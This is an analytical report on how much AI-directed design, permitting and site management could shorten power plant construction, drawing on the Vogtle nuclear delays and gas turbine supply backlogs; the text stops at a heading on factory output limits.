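# Whether AI-directed engineering could compress power plant construction timelines

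## How a power plant is built and what sets its schedule

A power plant project runs from the decision to build until the plant delivers electricity commercially. In the United States, this takes two to three years for a battery installation and more than ten for a large nuclear reactor. Much of that time passes before anyone pours concrete, while engineers design the plant, lenders decide whether to finance it, agencies review its effects, grid operators study whether their lines can carry its output, and factories make its largest parts. A good share of this work involves documents and models. That share is the first target of AI-directed engineering, in which AI systems design, document, plan and supervise a project while people or robots do the physical work.

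People disagree about how much time this could save. A US government project called Prometheus aims to halve reactor development times, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), and some growth theorists forecast that an economy run by advanced AI would add industrial capacity far faster than any economy has so far. Others argue that physical work sets the pace. An article in Utility Dive attributed the gas turbine shortage to limits on castings, factory space, assembly capacity and skilled people, and preparing permit applications faster would not increase the supply of any of these. The disagreement is about which steps determine the finish date and whether information, people, factory capacity or physics limits them.

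### The stages of a project

Most large US projects start with a utility's long-range planning, according to Gorgian's *Delivering the Energy Transition*, a brief from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The utility or a private developer chooses a technology, evaluates sites, acquires land and water rights and arranges finance. Design starts at the same time. It moves from a concept to a preliminary design detailed enough to specify the main equipment, and then to the detailed drawings and construction plans that contractors work from.

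Permits come next, and for a gas plant they require studies of soil, archaeology, wildlife, stormwater and air quality. The textbook chapter *Natural Gas Generators* gives a range of 3 to 12 months for approvals, depending on the jurisdiction, though the sources for its figures vary in quality. A reactor also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that reviews civilian reactor designs and sites.

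To connect to the grid, the developer files a request with the grid operator, whose engineers study how the plant would affect the network and which upgrades it requires. The parties then sign an interconnection agreement, and the owner of the transmission lines builds the connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) reports that the typical project completed in 2024 took 55 months from request to commercial operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. For 2025, the American Public Power Association reported a median of well over three years just to reach a signed agreement. The wait may have begun to shrink. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for projects that started operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. These figures overstate how much of the delay comes from the grid, because they include time the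 developer spends seeking permits, buying equipment and building.

A gas plant also needs a pipeline connection, which requires its own route study, agreement, permits and construction. *Natural Gas Generators* puts the time for a new pipeline at roughly five years, though a plant can start on liquefied or compressed gas delivered by truck.

Developers tend to order equipment early because the largest machines take the longest to arrive. Brattle's *2025 CONE Report for PJM* estimates what new plants cost in the eastern US grid region that PJM operates. It assumes that a gas plant's developer finalizes the main equipment contract in month 5 of a 50-month project and has spent half the capital cost by about month 16. Developers who order early therefore commit money while other parts of the project are still uncertain.

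Site work then begins with the civil works, in which crews level the ground, lay roads and drainage, and pour foundations. During erection, they set the machines on those foundations and connect them with pipes and cables. A combined-cycle plant, which also uses the gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, needs both kinds of turbine, a large boiler between them and a condenser. Commissioning comes last and covers the tests and adjustments between the end of construction and commercial operation. Engineers pressure-test the pipework, check the control logic, synchronise the generators with the grid and measure emissions. *Natural Gas Generators* allows two to four months for this, and up to six for a complicated plant.

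Permitting, financing, contracting, procurement and the grid application run in parallel in Gorgian's scheme. The physical stages can overlap less, because crews have to build a foundation before they can install the turbine on it, and finish welding a steam line before they can test it.

### Typical durations

Published durations differ widely, partly because they start at different points in a project. The US Energy Information Administration's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), which describes the inputs to the agency's forecasting model, gives the shortest. Brattle's figures cover project development as a private investor would plan it. Gorgian's ranges start with the first site studies.

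| Plant | EIA | Brattle | Gorgian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 3 years | 50 months | – |
| Simple-cycle gas (no steam turbine) | 2 years | 44 months | – |
| Large light water reactor | 6 years | – | over 10 years |
| Solar farm | 2 years, with or without batteries | – | 3–6 years, without batteries |
| Batteries alone | 1 year | 20 months | 2–3 years |

Brattle's estimated schedule for a combined-cycle gas plant is 18 months longer than in its 2022 study. For a simple-cycle plant, the estimate rose by 24 months, from 20 to 44. Brattle attributes the increases to the tight market for turbines and other major components, and harder engineering could not explain changes this large in three years.

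Developers who start now may wait longer still. GridLab (2025) found that new combined-cycle plants often cannot come online before 2030 or 2031. The manufacturer GE Vernova says in Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that large turbines it ships in 2030 or 2031 will enter service in 2032 or 2033, after about 18 months of further site work. Site work takes much less time than these dates suggest. Turbomachinery International (2026) reported that the contractor for a 1,425-megawatt combined-cycle plant in Georgia would move onto the site in the second quarter of 2026 and that the owner expected to operate the plant in 2029, about three years later.

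These are all plans or model inputs, and real projects tend to overrun them. Fulleman and Moglen, also at EPRI, found that actual timelines vary widely and that year-long delays are common.

### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps in a project. According to *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, its length determines the earliest possible completion date. Steps off the path have float, which is the amount of time they can slip without delaying the finish date. Finishing one of these steps sooner adds to its float but doesn't make the plant open earlier.

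What sets the schedule differs by type of plant. For solar farms, Gorgian identifies two candidates, grid connection and permits, neither of which involves a scarce machine. Developers in PJM have asked to move 330 project milestones since 2023, and PJM (2025) lists permitting as a cause 101 times, more than any other named cause. It lists missing material 78 times, counting both the developers' own equipment and that of the transmission owners. These figures count requests, not months lost, and a permit can be late for reasons other than slow drafting. Gorgian notes that solar projects in rural areas have stopped altogether because the community opposed them.

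### Lead time and fabrication time

Equipment lead time runs from order to delivery, including the wait for a factory slot. (EIA uses "lead time" for the whole plant.) Fabrication time is how long the factory takes to make one unit after starting work on it. The two are nearly equal when demand is slack, but lead time is now much longer. *Natural Gas Generators* gives 10 to 30 weeks as the normal manufacturing time for industrial gas generators, which include machines much smaller than a power station's main turbine, and reports waits of up to seven or eight years in some recent cases. Most of the large turbines that customers booked with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in the second quarter of 2026 are due for delivery between 2028 and 2030, according to Power Magazine, and GE Vernova has sold most of its output through 2030.

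A simple approximation shows why the distinction matters:

lead time ≈ (orders ahead in the queue ÷ factory output per year) + fabrication time

Suppose a factory finishes 30 turbines a year, each turbine takes 12 months to make, and 90 orders are ahead of a new customer's. The queue takes three years to clear, so the lead time is 48 months. If the factory cuts production time to 6 months per turbine but still finishes only 30 a year because its supply of castings has not grown, the lead time falls to 42 months. If it instead doubles its output while each turbine still takes 12 months, the lead time falls to 30 months. A customer in a long queue gains more from higher output than from faster production of each turbine.

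Some gains in output come from better planning. Mitsubishi's Takasago works used to assemble turbines in the sequence customers ordered them, which forced frequent changes between models. The company now plans to build five to ten of the same model in a row to reduce changeover time. Software could do this kind of scheduling, but producing more castings and training more machinists takes investment and time.

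### Three degrees of AI involvement

Forecasts about AI and construction often don't specify what the AI would do. In its most limited role, AI would draft and check documents such as drawings, equipment specifications, permit applications, and the models used in grid studies. Human engineers would still sign the results, and human crews would build as before. This can shorten design and the applicant's part of permitting, but it shortens the review only if the agency or grid operator also changes its methods.

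In a second form, AI directs human crews. It would assign crews to work areas each day, make sure parts arrive before they are needed, and compare photographs of finished work with the drawings. This would save time by reducing waiting and rework, which is work done again because the design changed, the first attempt was faulty or its records were incomplete. The savings may be considerable. In an undated Power Magazine article on late combined-cycle projects, based on confidential interviews, every source blamed the delays primarily on shortfalls in labour productivity and quality, both on site and among suppliers. Where site crews were at fault, the underlying problem was often too little experience or training. Close direction could make up for some of that inexperience, but it would not relieve a regional shortage of welders.

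In the most far-reaching form of AI-directed engineering, AI directs robots. This is the only form in which labour supply stops being a limit, since the project can add machines and run them through the night. It also depends the most on technology other than AI, because somebody has to build large numbers of robots that can handle pipe, cable and reinforcing steel on an uneven site.

### A worked example

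This example uses round numbers for a hypothetical gas plant. Preliminary design takes 6 months, after which the developer orders the turbine. Permits arrive at month 24, and civil works then take 18 months. Erection takes 10 months and cannot begin until the turbine is on site and the civil works are complete. Commissioning takes another 6 months.

With a turbine lead time of 48 months, the turbine arrives at month 54. The civil works finish at month 42, so they could run a year late without delaying erection. Erection runs from month 54 to month 64, and commissioning ends at month 70.

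If AI did the design and permit work ten times faster, the developer would order the turbine after 0.6 months and have permits after 2.4. Civil works would finish at month 20.4, but the turbine would not arrive until month 48.6, and the plant would be complete at month 64.6. Although the permits would come 21.6 months sooner, the plant would deliver electricity only 5.4 months sooner, shortening the schedule by 8%.

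Suppose instead that the turbine takes 12 months to arrive. With paperwork at its ordinary pace, the turbine reaches the site at month 18 and waits two years for the foundations, and the plant is complete at month 58. With the faster paperwork, civil works finish at month 20.4 and the plant is complete at month 36.4. The same AI system now saves 21.6 months, or 37%.

| Turbine lead time | Finish, ordinary paperwork | Finish, paperwork ten times faster | Saving |
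|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | month 58 | month 36.4 | 37% |
| 24 months | month 58 | month 40.6 | 30% |
| 36 months | month 58 | month 52.6 | 9% |
| 48 months | month 70 | month 64.6 | 8% |
| 60 months | month 82 | month 76.6 | 7% |

A short formula reproduces the two main results. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

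S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In this formula, p is the share of the critical path that AI accelerates, s is how many times faster AI makes that share, and S is the speed-up of the whole project. Both cases below use an s of 10. With a 48-month turbine lead time, the critical path consists of design, turbine delivery, erection and commissioning. AI speeds up only the 6 months of design, out of 70 months in total, so p is 6/70, or about 0.09. S is then 1.08, and the schedule falls from 70 months to 64.6. With a 12-month lead time, the critical path runs through the permits and civil works instead. AI speeds up the first 24 of its 58 months, so p is 24/58, or 0.41. S is then 1.59, and the schedule falls from 58 months to 36.4.

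The formula holds only while the same chain of steps remains the longest. At a 24-month lead time, it would again predict a finish in month 36.4, but the plant would actually be finished in month 40.6, because the critical path shifts to the turbine partway through the reduction in permitting time. Errors of this kind always make the predicted finish too early.

The formula can also be used to test claims that AI will halve a schedule. Even if paperwork took no time, S could not exceed 1/(1 − p), so paperwork must make up at least half of the critical path. If paperwork becomes ten times faster, the required share is 56%. The gas plant with a 48-month wait falls far short of that. A solar farm might reach it, since Gorgian's ranges put development at about two-thirds of the total, and making all of that ten times faster would give a speed-up of 2.5. That is an upper limit, because development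 includes waiting for other people's decisions and for grid upgrades to be built. For a large reactor, if the gap between EIA's six years and Gorgian's ten is all licensing and preparation, p is about 0.4 and the same tenfold improvement gives a speed-up of about 1.6. A developer who wanted to halve the schedule would therefore have to shorten construction as well.

How much time the gas plant would save by automating construction as well as paperwork depends on the turbine's lead time. Even if robots completed the civil works and erection instantly, and the documents were also faster, a plant with a 48-month lead time would still not be ready until month 54.6, a saving of 22%. With a 12-month lead time, it would be ready at month 18.6, in less than a third of the original time. AI can get past the 48-month limit only by working in the turbine factory and among its suppliers as well as on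 the building site.

Developers can also get around the queue by joining it before they have a project. The power developer Joulent secured scarce turbines for a data-centre plant in west Texas years before it signed customers, and Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) reports that the head start helped it win the contract. In the example, a developer whose reserved turbine arrives at month 18 is in the same position as the buyer who waits 12 months, however long the queue is for everyone else, and faster permits would bring its plant forward by the full 21.6 months. A competitor that ordered its turbine only after preliminary design and faced a four-year queue would gain 5.4 months from the same software.

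## Records of completed plants: where the time went

The worked example took the length of each step as given. On real projects, steps often take much longer than planned, and AI can recover the lost time only if it can address the cause of the delay. Nuclear plants have the most detailed records, because regulators inspect the work closely and owners who overspend have to justify the cost before they can charge customers for it. The best-documented case is Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia. Both use the AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor of about 1,100 megawatts designed by Westinghouse. China has built the same model, so the two countries can be compared.

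### Vogtle Units 3 and 4

State regulators approved the two reactors in 2009, according to S&P Global. The original in-service dates were April 2016 and April 2017, as Roetger and Jacobs (2021), in *Direct Testimony of Steven D. Roetger, William R. Jacobs, Jr., Ph.D*, recall. Roetger led the monitoring of the project for the staff of Georgia's utility regulator, and Jacobs was its independent construction monitor. A schedule published in 2006, before anyone had ordered an AP1000, allowed 42 months from the first nuclear concrete to commercial operation. (First nuclear concrete is the pour that officially starts construction, although excavation and ordering begin well before it.)

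*Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Idaho National Laboratory, gives the actual dates. Crews poured the first concrete for Unit 3 in March 2013 and for Unit 4 that November. Unit 3 entered service in July 2023, 87 months after its original date, and Unit 4 in April 2024, 84 months late.

The Vogtle project was behind schedule before its foundations existed. In June 2012, *Persistent and New Problems at Vogtle Nuclear Project* (Warren, 2012) quoted testimony from Jacobs, the project's monitor, that it was at least 12 months late, partly because of a design revision and the need to redo reinforcing steel. Warren directed a campaign group that opposed the industry's account of the project, but the estimate was Jacobs's.

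Unfinished design was the most persistent problem. Construction started before engineers had finished the drawings, under a type of NRC licence that covers both construction and operation and is based on a complete design. Vogtle was the first project to go all the way through this licensing process. Each later departure from the approved design could require a licence amendment, with its own analysis and review. Vogtle needed more than 180 amendments, and Spangler and colleagues found that the requests were spread over almost the entire construction period.

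The modules were supposed to save time because factories would make large steel-and-concrete sections of the building and cranes would lift them in through the open top. But NRC inspectors found an inadequate quality assurance programme at the Lake Charles module factory, and the repairs took up part of the time the modules were expected to save. The open-top method also made late modules more disruptive, since cranes have to place modules in a strict order and one missing module holds up those that follow.

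By the second half of 2016, the Georgia nuclear project was completing an average of 0.7% of its total work a month, according to testimony reported in ENR's *Plan to Accelerate Georgia Nuclear Power Project Failed Badly*. At that pace, building a whole plant would take almost 12 years. The contractors still had no fully integrated schedule, although the regulator's staff had been asking for one for about five years.

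Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of the main owner, Georgia Power, took over the site and brought in Bechtel as construction contractor. Southern Nuclear inherited about 11,000 work packages that nobody had properly closed. A work package holds the instructions for one piece of work and the signatures that prove it was done. The longest delay in the company's new estimates was 33 months per unit beyond the dates then in force, but both units finished 43 months after those dates.

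Productivity did not recover much. In 2020 and 2021, crews spent roughly 1.3 to 1.4 hours on each planned hour of work. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) converts this to a labour productivity of about 75% of plan.

Safety rules require a minimum distance between certain electrical cables so that one fire or fault cannot disable both a system and its backup. Late in 2020, Southern Nuclear discovered about 600 violations of these rules in 64 rooms of Unit 3. To correct one, electricians often had to disconnect the cable, pull it back, reroute it, reconnect it and retest the equipment. The work took hundreds of electricians, many of them from Unit 4, where their absence delayed critical tasks. The NRC issued two violations and cited extensive rework.

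Early in 2022 the owner announced a further delay of three to six months, this time because of problems with inspection records. Records for much of the material and equipment in Unit 3 were incomplete or missing, Southern Company's chief executive explained in World Nuclear News' *Further delay in startup of Vogtle AP1000s*, and The Current (2022) put the backlog at more than 10,000. The NRC would not let the operator load fuel until it had proof that the plant matched its licence. In a report to the state that year, Georgia Power listed repairs, work packages, inspection records, the handover of finished systems and the start-up tests among the main things on which Unit 3's schedule depended.

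### The same reactor in China

China started its first four AP1000s about four years before Vogtle, and they took nearly as long.

| Unit | First concrete | Planned duration | Actual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1 | April 2009 | 4.5 years | 9.4 years |
| Haiyang 1 | September 2009 | 5 years | 9.1 years |
| Sanmen 2 | December 2009 | 4.5 years | 8.9 years |
| Haiyang 2 | June 2010 | 5 years | 8.6 years |
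| Vogtle 3 | March 2013 | 4 years | 10.3 years |
| Vogtle 4 | November 2013 | 4 years | 10.4 years |

The Chinese sites took about twice as long as planned, despite cheaper labour and an industry that was building other reactors at the same time. This is evidence against blaming Vogtle's troubles on American regulation or labour. The Chinese sites shared some of Vogtle's problems, including late design revisions and difficulty with the modules. Their other problems included safety requirements that regulators revised after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and reactor coolant pumps that the manufacturer had to redesign and retest.

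The second Chinese series is going much faster. Its units are CAP1000s, a version of the AP1000 adapted to Chinese standards and suppliers, and the first started in 2022. Crews took an average of 1,249 days from first concrete to install the reactor vessel in the first series, compared with 547 in the second. Spangler and colleagues put the average reduction across five early milestones at 48%.

That figure covers only the first half of construction, up to the placing of the containment vessel's top head, the last of the five milestones. It leaves out the later stages, in which Vogtle's cable and record problems came to light. None of the CAP1000s was due to finish before 2027. The best evidence from a completed plant is Shidao Bay, where a larger reactor derived from the AP1000 reached the grid 1,961 days after first concrete, 39% sooner than the first-series average. It took about 5.3 years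 against a planned 4.7. The target for a CAP1000 is also roughly 4.7 years. According to NucNet, Westinghouse counts 14 AP1000-type units under construction in China.

South Korea and Japan, like China, have had construction times below the global median since 1990, according to *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). The paper adds that independently verified cost data from all three countries are largely missing, which makes it hard to tell how much they spent to build quickly.

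### What the studies measured

Most research on overruns is about cost, which is an imperfect guide to construction time, although long projects tend to be expensive. To test whether repeating a design made it cheaper, Eash-Gates and colleagues started with the overnight costs of 107 US reactors, meaning their costs without interest. Costs rose within all four of the standard designs they examined, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

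One study split the cost of a Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These are the costs of engineering, purchasing, scheduling, field supervision and temporary buildings, rather than the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself. A US government cost database from 1988 attributed the growth to new safety rules, designs that kept changing in response to them, rework, and too little time between engineering and construction.

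For a closer look they modelled the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. Leaving aside minor materials, its direct cost per watt is

C = Σ (V/Q) × (f × p + w/v)

The sum runs over the materials in each part of the structure. V is the volume of that part, Q the plant's electrical capacity, f the share of the volume the material fills, p its price, w the hourly wage and v the volume a worker installs in an hour. Because v is in the denominator, halving it doubles the labour cost of each cubic metre. Between 1976 and 1987, v fell by about 50% for concrete and 40% for steel, five to six times faster than the decline in construction generally. At Vogtle and its abandoned sister project, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, workers installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's estimating guidelines assume, and steel three to four times more slowly.

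Interviews with workers from the earlier period suggest why. Craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials or tools, overcrowded work areas, or scheduling conflicts between trades. A survey at six plants attributed 27% of the unproductive time to missing materials and tools, or about 20% of all scheduled hours. If crews had worked through those hours, productive time would have risen from 25% to 45% of the day, an 80% increase with no extra workers. The interviews are about forty years old, and no comparable survey from Vogtle is public.

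After 1987 the cause of the increase changed. The AP1000's passive cooling, which relies on natural air flow in an accident, needs a free-standing steel vessel inside the concrete building, with steel five times as thick as the old liner. This change added more to the containment's cost than any other, and better scheduling would not remove any of the steel. In a scenario with automated construction and better site management, the containment would cost 34% less than in 2017, but still 30% more than in 1976.

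Shirvan's *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000* (MIT, 2024) comes closest of any study to assigning months to causes. It starts from the roughly 130 months that Vogtle took and estimates how much time the next two-unit plant would save if each problem went away.

| Problem that would not recur | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced site personnel | 30 months |
| Licence amendments under the new process | 28 months |
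| Unfinished design and work packages | 19 months |
| Ordinary learning from repetition | 13 months |
| Late parts and related civil rework | 12 months |
| Change of contractor after the bankruptcy | 10 months |

These savings add up to 112 months, which would leave 18 months to build a reactor. Shirvan projects that construction would take 80 to 96 months, a saving of 34 to 50. The sum is higher because it counts overlapping delays more than once. If a late drawing and a late pump hold up the same room for the same six months, studying each separately gives twelve months of delay, but the project loses only six. Fixing only the drawing would save nothing. Shirvan warns that the individual figures hold only when taken together. They also depend on assumptions, for example that licence amendments caused most of the lost productivity.

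*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* instead models a generic US reactor. In the model, a well-run project takes 72 months and a typical one takes 98. Rework and low productivity account for about 16.6 months of the 26-month difference, and supply chain delays account for the rest because the model includes no other cause. The split therefore depends partly on how the model was set up, and the productivity figure comes from Vogtle.

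### Which delays come from information

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff Webinar* (2023) treats low productivity and extensive rework as symptoms of root causes that include an incomplete design, a schedule with too little detail, poor documentation and weak risk assessment. The distinction matters for AI because a contractor who sees only low productivity might conclude that the site needs better workers, when the workers are actually waiting for a drawing.

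The documented delays can be sorted by what the project lacked at the time.

| Delay | What was lacking |
|---|---|
| Unfinished or unbuildable drawings (Vogtle, V.C. Summer) | Information |
| Missing inspection records, open work packages (Vogtle) | Information |
| Crews waiting for tools, materials or space (older US plants) | Mostly information, some supply |
| Licence amendments (Vogtle) | Information, then the regulator's time |
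| Cables too close together (Vogtle) | Information at first, then electricians |
| Inexperienced crews (Vogtle, V.C. Summer) | Labour, partly information |
| Faulty modules (Vogtle, V.C. Summer) | Factory quality and skilled labour |
| Coolant pump redesign (Sanmen, Haiyang) | A working pump, which took physical testing |
| Bankruptcy and pandemic (Vogtle) | Money and healthy staff |

The top rows are the strongest reason to expect AI to help. Finishing drawings, checking them against one another, ordering tasks so that trades don't collide and chasing missing signatures are all work on documents and data, which AI systems can do quickly and in parallel. When Southern Nuclear investigated the cable problems at Vogtle, for example, it found that the people responsible for electrical installation didn't know all the requirements, which were scattered over several layers of design documents.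 Software with access to all of those documents could have given each crew the spacing rules for the room it was working in, though electricians would still have had to move any cables already in the wrong place.

Nuclear work has more of these failures than other construction because a reactor needs complete records, as well as sound construction, before it can operate. A gas plant with a missing weld record may still start, but a reactor may not load fuel until someone finds the record or inspects the weld again, even if the weld is perfect. A small design change can also require new safety analysis and a licence amendment, as well as new drawings.

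Gas and solar plants have less construction time to save. The plans described earlier allow about three years on site for the combined-cycle plant in Georgia and two years in all for a solar farm with batteries. If better information cut site work by a quarter, the gas plant would save nine months and a reactor like Vogtle 3 would save 31. Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter showed in 2003 that very large projects of many kinds run late and over budget, but nuclear plants do so more often, and by more, than other electricity projects, according to research reviewed by Eash-Gates and colleagues. That research links the difference to nuclear plants' less modular design and more complicated governance.

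A crude calculation suggests that information failures account for two or three of the nearly eleven years Vogtle took. Dividing Shirvan's maximum saving of 50 months in proportion to the separate estimates attributes 21 months, or 16% of the schedule, to the unfinished design and the licence amendments. Counting all of the crews' inexperience as a lack of information raises that to 34 months, or 26%.

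A developer who builds another AP1000 will recover much of that time without AI, because the Department of Energy considers the design complete, as Canary Media's *To meet US nuclear goals, big reactors need to get built today* reported in 2024. Shirvan's figure of 80 to 96 months is already based on a complete design. AI would have to find its savings in those months, and Shirvan attributes the gap with China's 60-month schedule partly to differences in workers' daily shift hours. AI could save more time on reactors that nobody has built yet, because their developers still have the unfinished drawings and the amendments ahead of them.

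### Whether better information would have been enough

At Vogtle, much of the information about cable separation problems was available. When Southern Nuclear re-estimated the project in 2017, two entries in its risk register listed cable separation as a potential problem. In November 2019, crews installed the first cable that violated separation requirements, and more than a year passed before anyone entered the problem in the system for correcting defects. Inspectors carried out about 40,000 inspections between 2018 and 2020 but wrote only about 50 formal defect reports, because they usually just told the crew what to change to pass.

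*Direct Testimony of Joseph A. Miller Jr. and Michael Skaggs* describes a schedule of more than 200,000 networked activities, with the critical path recalculated every week. Miller and Skaggs judged the project's controls to be as good as or better than industry practice, but they were testifying for Georgia Power, which was asking to recover $8.8 billion from customers, so they had reason to be generous. Nobody disputes that the schedule existed, yet the project's completion date kept slipping by almost a month every month.

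Roetger and Jacobs blame managers for setting dates that the site could not meet. They say managers then concentrated on visible milestones and postponed the remaining work. Inspections suffered, defects accumulated, and crews had to redo work. According to Power Magazine, the monitors had also complained in 2020 that testing equipment before construction was finished made the work less efficient. Miller and Skaggs defend the aggressive schedule, arguing that each month saved was worth $90 million to $100 million. An owner with that much money at stake could give an AI system similarly unrealistic dates.

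The cable case still partly supports using AI. A system that logged every failed inspection, without omitting any to spare a colleague paperwork, would have shown a pattern within weeks. But it would have helped only if someone had stopped the electrical work and accepted a missed milestone. Giving AI-directed engineering the authority to stop work is a larger change than using software to write reports for managers.

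Unit 4 provides a rough test of what better information does on its own, and it suggests that when labour is short, better records save money but perhaps very little time. Southern Nuclear introduced a "sign as you go" rule there, so that engineers and inspectors completed the records while the work was fresh. Requests for engineering help fell by about half compared with Unit 3, key tests went 38% to 76% faster, and the unit cost about 20% less. Yet the time from first concrete to operation was the same to within a month or so, because the two units shared a workforce and Unit 4 waited whenever Unit 3 needed electricians. Stewart (2022) simulated reactor construction in an MIT thesis and also found that large reactors ran 40% to 50% late when the local labour pool was too small.

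International comparisons don't isolate the effect of information either. The reactors in Georgia and China aren't identical, since US rules required changes to protect the building against aircraft impact. Comparing the two Chinese series at least holds the country constant, but almost everything else changed between them. By the second series, the design was finished, crews and managers had experience, domestic suppliers provided more than 80% of the content, and the industry could plan for many further orders. The first series also had to deal with the response to Fukushima. Any of these differences could account for a large part of the 48%.

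Even the month-by-month history of a single site leaves the causes uncertain. In late 2021, about eight chains of work at Unit 3 were within hours of being the longest, and the critical path moved among them from day to day, so removing the delay on any one would have saved almost nothing. At the spent fuel pool, a test leader looking for leaks doubled the air pressure under the floor without a review, the panels buckled, and the repairs lasted until about January 2022. Miller and Skaggs maintain that the accident did not delay the plant, because other work was running even later.

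Published milestone dates can't settle such questions. They show when a module was installed, but not how many hours of labour it took or why the crew started late. Spangler and colleagues call them inconclusive even on whether Unit 4 was built faster than Unit 3. Only six AP1000s are in operation, too few to separate the causes statistically. The missing evidence is a log, kept for a whole project, of what each idle crew was waiting for. An analyst could use it to rerun the schedule with the late drawings arriving on time and everything else unchanged, and see how much earlier the plant would have opened.

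## Supply data: equipment factories and skilled workers

Gas plants lose less time to rework than reactors do, and more to waiting for their turbines. In the worked example, much faster paperwork saved only 5.4 months because the turbine had a 48-month lead time. The largest manufacturer's order book in mid-2026 implied a wait of about 56 months.

### Order books for large gas turbines

GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. They count orders in gigawatts (GW), and a large combined-cycle plant produces roughly one gigawatt. At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract, up from 100 GW three months earlier, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Only 53 GW of that was firm orders, and the other 63 GW was slot reservations,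 in which customers pay to hold a place in the production schedule and confirm the order later. The company shipped 3 GW that quarter and signed contracts for 20 GW.

By July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for gas turbines to be delivered in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). It had already contracted more than half of its 2031 output (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*).

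Orders slowed in the third quarter but still exceeded output. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports 52 GW of new turbine agreements for the first nine months. If first-quarter shipments were similar to the second quarter's, about 40 GW of these agreements came in the first half and about 12 GW in the third quarter. The factories were due to produce about 5 GW that quarter. GE Vernova now expects to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of the year, up from its July forecast of 125 GW.

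Siemens Energy had firm orders for 69 GW of gas turbines at the end of June, after booking 15 GW and shipping 6 GW in three months. The comparable figure for GE Vernova is 53 GW. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy expected 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, including reservations. The company's results for the quarter ending in June put its total backlog, including grid equipment and wind turbines, at €164 billion. Penrod's *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026) reports that executives suggested high turbine demand could last until 2035.

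Jaffe gives Mitsubishi's backlog as 35 GW in one place and 32 GW in another, up from 23 GW in 2025. Customers ordered 38 GW from all manufacturers in three months, 71% more than a year earlier, according to *Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026). GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together can deliver about 38 GW in a year.

Each month that a customer waited to order a turbine delayed delivery by more than two months. In December 2025, GE Vernova had sold out through 2028 and had less than 10% of 2029 left, according to Megaproject (2025). A customer who signed then could expect a turbine in late 2029, while one who signed about eight months later could expect it around the middle of 2031.

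### The length of the queue

Dividing a manufacturer's backlog by its annual output gives a first estimate of the wait for a turbine. The backlog includes turbines already being built, so this estimate covers fabrication as well as the time before work begins.

| Manufacturer | Backlog, June 2026 | Annual output | Backlog ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, with reservations | 116 GW | 20 GW | 5.8 years |
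| GE Vernova, firm orders only | 53 GW | 20 GW | 2.7 years |
| Siemens Energy, firm orders only | 69 GW | 15–16 GW | 4.3–4.6 years |

GE Vernova's 20 GW is the annual rate it planned to reach in the third quarter of 2026. It expected full-year shipments in the "high teens" of gigawatts, according to Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. At the second quarter's pace of 3 GW per quarter, clearing the backlog would take almost ten years, but deliveries vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

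Siemens Energy tells customers to expect a wait of about three years, compared with the 4.3 to 4.6 years in the table. It shipped 6 GW in the quarter to June, a pace that would, if sustained, amount to 24 GW a year and clear the backlog in 2.9 years. Some customers also book turbines for later than the earliest available date because their sites won't be ready, which leaves earlier slots open for new buyers. Mitsubishi's output is harder to estimate. Its recent orders are mostly due two to four years after signing, which would fit output of 9 to 17 GW a year.

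The calculation also assumes constant output, but GE Vernova plans to produce 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The next table applies those plans to the June backlog, assuming that output stays at 20 GW through 2027 and reaches 27 GW in 2029.

| Period | Output | Left of the 116 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 GW | 106 GW |
| 2027 | 20 GW | 86 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 62 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 35 GW |
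| 2030 | 30 GW | 5 GW |

The last 5 GW would take the first two months of 2031, so a customer who joined the queue at the end of June 2026 would wait about 56 months, close to the dates the company quotes. Without the expansion the wait would be about 70 months, so the whole expansion would save that customer about 14 months.

Fabrication accounts for a small part of the 4.7-year wait. In the slack market of the late 2010s, a buyer could usually get a large turbine, including its castings and forgings, within about two years, so fabrication takes no longer than that. Nobody works on the new customer's machine for at least the first 2.7 years. If fabrication takes the 12 months assumed in the earlier example, the idle wait is 3.7 years.

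### What limits factory output

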